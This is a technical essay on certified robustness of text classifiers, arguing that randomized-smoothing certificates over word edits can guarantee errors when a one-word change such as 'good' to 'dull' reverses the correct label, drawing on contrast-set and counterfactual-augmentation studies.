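Take an invented review of 12 words, "This is a good film about two brothers who run a ferry". Several one-word edits reverse its verdict:

| Edit | Right label afterwards | Edit distance | Hamming distance | Covered by a good synonym list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" to "great" | positive | 1 | 1 | yes |
| "good" to "dull" | negative | 1 | 1 | no |
| "is" to "isn't" | negative | 1 | 1 | no |
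| "not" added after "is" | negative | 1 | undefined | no |

An edit-distance certificate with a radius of one covers all four rows, so a classifier that gets the original right must get the last three wrong. A Hamming certificate doesn't cover the added "not", because it adds a word, but it does cover "isn't", which also negates the sentence. A radius measured in raw word vectors can have the same problem, since the vectors for "good" and "bad" are often close together.

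Suppose the classifier votes on 12 masked copies of the review, each showing a different one of its 12 words. A certificate for one changed word then requires at least 8 positive votes. Only one copy shows "good", the word that decides the right answer, so at least seven of the positive votes come from copies that show words such as "ferry" or "brothers". The review with "dull" produces the same seven copies, so it also gets a positive majority, which is wrong.

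A classifier is thus too sensitive if its label changes when the right answer doesn't, and too invariant if its label stays the same when the right answer changes. Attack programs search for the first kind of error. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) test for the second kind with contrast sets, which they build by making small edits that usually change the right label. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of these sets. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same within a given radius, which rules out the first kind of error there but guarantees the second kind wherever the right answer changes.

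Certified accuracy doesn't count these errors, because it uses only the correct label of the test text, not the correct labels of its neighbours. A classifier that labels the ferry review positive under every one-word edit scores higher at radius one than a classifier that switches to negative when an edit introduces "dull".

### Opposite texts limit each other's radius

The limit is tighter if the classifier has to be right on both texts. Two texts at distance *m* are connected by a chain of *m* single edits. If their certified radii add up to *m* or more, some text in the chain lies within both radii, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. So the radii can add up to at most *m* − 1. For texts one word apart, both radii must be zero. Texts five words apart could have radii of two and two, or four and zero.

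This also limits certified accuracy. If a test set consists of such pairs, each at most four edits apart, no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 50 percent at radius two.

Smoothing can reach the limit for a pair of texts. If two 40-word texts with opposite labels differ in five positions and smoothing masks 90 percent of the words, about 43 percent of the masked copies show at least one of the five differing words. The other 57 percent are the same for both texts. In the best balanced case, the base classifier labels every copy in the first group correctly and splits the rest evenly between the two labels. The right label then wins about 71 percent of the vote on each text, which is enough to certify two changed words but not three.

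### How many words do people change?

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers rejected about 2 percent of the revisions and kept one for each of 2,440 reviews. Workers similarly revised SNLI sentence pairs, changing one sentence in each pair so that a different label applied. Gardner and colleagues had specialists, often the people who built the original test sets, write the altered texts for ten datasets.

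The printed examples give an idea of the distances. The counts below ignore punctuation:

| Task | Edit | Change of label | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | "three children" to "many children" | contradiction to entailment | 1 |
| The same task | "elderly woman" to "elderly person" | entailment to neutral | 1 |
| Which event came first? | "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" | before to after | 1 |
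| Is an argument for or against a claim? | "worn" to "banned" in the claim | against to for | 1 |
| Film review, excerpt | "worst" to "wildest", "3 stars" to "8 stars" | negative to positive | 2 |
| Film review, longer excerpt | several phrases rewritten | negative to positive | 21 |

No useful radius exists for the first four examples, because a classifier that labels both versions correctly can't have a certified radius of even one word around either.

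Changing the right answer for a long film review can take more than a few edits. The last example is a 51-word excerpt from the contrast sets, and its revision changes more than a third of the words. The median certified radius on IMDB is two or three edits at the usual noise rates, which is far too small to cover this revision. The star-rating example is also an excerpt, so the rest of that review may have needed changes too.

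A human revision gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest text with a different label, because people aim for natural text rather than the shortest edit. Editors also disagree about what to change. Kaushik and colleagues compared two editors' revisions of the same review and found that, of the positions changed by either editor, both had changed 42 percent in the shortest reviews but only 16 percent in the longest. The label of a long review can evidently be reversed in several ways, some of which may change far fewer words than the printed example does.

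Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) write in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that most methods for producing such revisions rely on minimal edits, which they consider simplistic. They generate looser rewrites instead because these gave better training data. Minimal edits are more informative for judging a radius, since one close text with a different label is enough to make the radius too large.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that editors may change only a few of the features that carry the label. A revised review can therefore be clearly negative and still contain some of its old praise. This is a problem for smoothing, because many of the random copies will keep that praise but lose the words that overturn it.

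### Do ordinary classifiers notice these edits?

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers and tested them on the original and the revised reviews:

| Classifier | Training reviews | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear word-count model | 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| BERT | 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| BERT | 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 93.2% | 93.9% |

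The linear model does no better than guessing on the revised reviews. It had learned to use words such as "romantic" and "horror", which correlate with a verdict in the training data but don't express one, and editors leave those words in place. BERT does much better, and adding a fairly small number of revised reviews to its training data closes the gap between its accuracy on original and revised reviews.

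BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8 percent on the originals to 84.2 percent on the contrast sets, and it got both versions right for 77.8 percent of the pairs. People scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the altered reviews, so the edits had not made the task harder for careful readers. On the task of ordering events, where one word can change the answer, the tested system got every version right in only 40.6 percent of the sets.

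Neither experiment included a smoothed classifier, but testing one would be easy. One would certify each original review and count how often its revision lies inside the certified region. Whenever it does, a classifier that labeled the original correctly is guaranteed to mislabel the revision. A smoothed classifier may miss a decisive edit even outside that region, so one would also compare its accuracy on the revisions with the unsmoothed model's.

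### What happens when the opinion words disappear

The masking experiments of Zeng and colleagues give indirect evidence, because heavy masking cost far more accuracy on SST-2 than on AG News:

| Masking rate | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.2% | 96.2% |
| 60% | 84.3% | 95.7% |
| 80% | 81.4% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 49.6% | 91.1% |

To explain the collapse on SST-2, Zeng and colleagues describe a text of neutral words and one positive word, "love". If the method masks less than half of the words, "love" is visible in more than half of the copies and the vote is correct. With heavier masking, most copies hide it. Certifying even one word requires this heavier masking, so in this example no certificate exists at the masking rates that reliably give the right answer.

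Hidden opinion words don't fully explain the 49.6 percent accuracy, though. At 80 percent masking, a fifth of the copies still show "love". If the classifier's guesses on the other copies split evenly, positive gets 60 percent of the vote, so the label is right but has no certificate. The same holds at 90 percent masking, with a smaller lead. Accuracy no better than guessing therefore suggests that the failed training at this rate is also responsible.

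Results on the much longer IMDB reviews support this reading. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, masking 95 percent of the words reduced accuracy to 50.00 percent, while deleting 95 percent left it at 85.58 percent. Both methods leave about 12 words of an average review, so those words must often have been enough to recognise the verdict. The classifier given masked reviews failed to learn from the remaining words, perhaps because of the long rows of mask symbols.

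The steady decline on SST-2 before the collapse is better evidence that sentiment depends on few words, although the sentences are also shorter than the news items. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because with 95 percent of the words in AG News masked, the classifier still picked the right one of four topics 85.8 percent of the time. At that level of masking, a 40-word news item shows only two words, about as many as an SST-2 sentence at 90 percent.

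Huang and colleagues' results at extreme deletion rates allow a comparison between longer texts:

| Collection | Words left on average at 99% deletion | Accuracy at 50% deletion | Accuracy at 99% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2.3 | 94.34% | 68.02% |
| Spam-assassin | 2.3 | 98.19% | 84.19% |
| LUN | 2.7 | 99.29% | 86.89% |
| SatNews | 3.8 | 94.97% | 85.81% |

IMDB reviews and Spam-assassin e-mails have nearly the same average length, but accuracy falls by 26 points on the reviews and by 14 on the e-mails. The gap fits the idea that evidence of spam is spread more widely through a text than evidence of an opinion. It may also reflect a difference in how common the more common label is in each collection, because a classifier with little evidence can score well by guessing that label.

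Huang and colleagues draw the same distinction in discussing their method's limits. They write that sentiment can rest on a single adjective, while fake news detection typically relies on features of the whole text. They also suggest that smoothing reduces accuracy more on IMDB because sentiment classifiers react to names and to single words such as "not". A sentiment classifier should respond to "not", but changing its verdict when an actor's name changes is a fault that smoothing may correct.

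### Can the certificate leave out edits that change the meaning?

The condition on meaning in Zeng and colleagues' journal article excludes any altered text that human annotators would label differently or couldn't decide how to label. With this definition, a certificate for a correctly labelled text never requires a wrong answer, because every text it covers has the same correct label.

But the condition isn't used to compute the radius. The classifier still calls the ferry review positive after "good" becomes "dull", and the condition only excludes that error from the claim.

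A synonym list also affects the random copies. If "dull" is not in the perturbation set of "good", the copies of the two reviews can differ and get different votes. The classifier can then keep its label when "good" becomes "great" and still change it when "good" becomes "dull". If every permitted combination of swaps keeps the right label, the certificate can safely cover the whole text, and the argument about a radius that is too large no longer applies.

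This depends on the list being right, and a wrong entry does more harm than a missing one. If a harmless synonym is missing, the text has no guarantee against that swap. If the list contains a swap that changes the right label, every certificate that covers it guarantees an error. Suppose each changeable word independently has a 1 percent chance that the list allows such a swap. A text with 20 changeable words then has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one word with such a swap, and a text with 100 has a 63 percent chance. SAFER and the interval method of Jia and colleagues allow every word to change at once, so a single such swap is enough to make their certificates guarantee an error.

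Whether an entry is bad also depends on the task. Replacing "woman" with "person" is harmless in most news items, but in the SNLI example it changed the answer from entailment to neutral. Small changes can also add up. Replacing "superb" with "good" or "loved" with "liked" hardly alters a review, but doing both might turn a five-star review into a four-star one. A list that is safe for labeling reviews positive or negative may therefore be unsafe for predicting their star ratings.

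### Are some labels safe from small edits?

The safe radius depends on the question the classifier answers as well as on the text. When the question is the topic, a small radius is usually harmless. If "rose" becomes "fell" in the Norvik item, the story is still about business, and a developer would want a certificate that covers this edit. But if a trading firm uses the same text to decide whether the news is good or bad for Norvik's shares, the edit reverses the right answer, and the same certificate would guarantee that the classifier gets one of the two versions wrong.

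Fake news is a weaker example than Huang and colleagues' contrast suggests. A few words will seldom change the correct label if it describes an article's style or the kind of outlet that published it. But if the label is meant to indicate whether the article is true, one wrong number or an added "not" can change it. A classifier that relies on features of the whole text would wrongly give the edited article the same label as before, and a certificate could prove that the label stays the same.

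Changing one word can also reverse the right answer in spam detection. A bank's genuine notice and a fraudulent copy may be identical except for the web address, which counts as one word. If a classifier has a certified radius of one or more on either message, it gives both the same label and gets one wrong. To get both right, such a classifier would have to check the address separately, outside the smoothed vote.

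### Accepting some of the errors

Developers can also read the radius as a limit on an attacker's influence and accept the resulting wrong answers. Whether this is reasonable depends on who wrote the altered text. Suppose a reviewer writes "good" and someone else secretly changes it to "dull". If the system is meant to recover the reviewer's opinion, positive is the right answer, and the certificate has served its purpose. If the reviewer wrote "dull", positive is an error. The classifier receives the same 12 words in both cases, so no training method can make it answer both correctly.

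One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. A mail provider mostly wants to stop spammers from disguising spam, so it needs certificates for messages labelled as spam. Honest messages within a few edits of a spam message then end up in the spam folder, which may be acceptable if users can recover them. The same trade-off would be bad for genuine bank notices, because fraudsters deliberately write messages that are close to them.

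For film reviews, how often a certified radius covers texts that deserve the opposite label depends on length. In a long review that repeats its verdict in several places, a radius of two edits probably covers few such texts. SST-2 sentences often have fewer than 20 words, and a certificate for any two substitutions also covers changing "is" to "isn't" or replacing the only adjectives. Zeng and colleagues report such certificates for more than half of these sentences and present this as a strength. Even if the correct radius is one word, as seems likely, many of those certificates probably also prove that the classifier mislabels a sentence that means the opposite.
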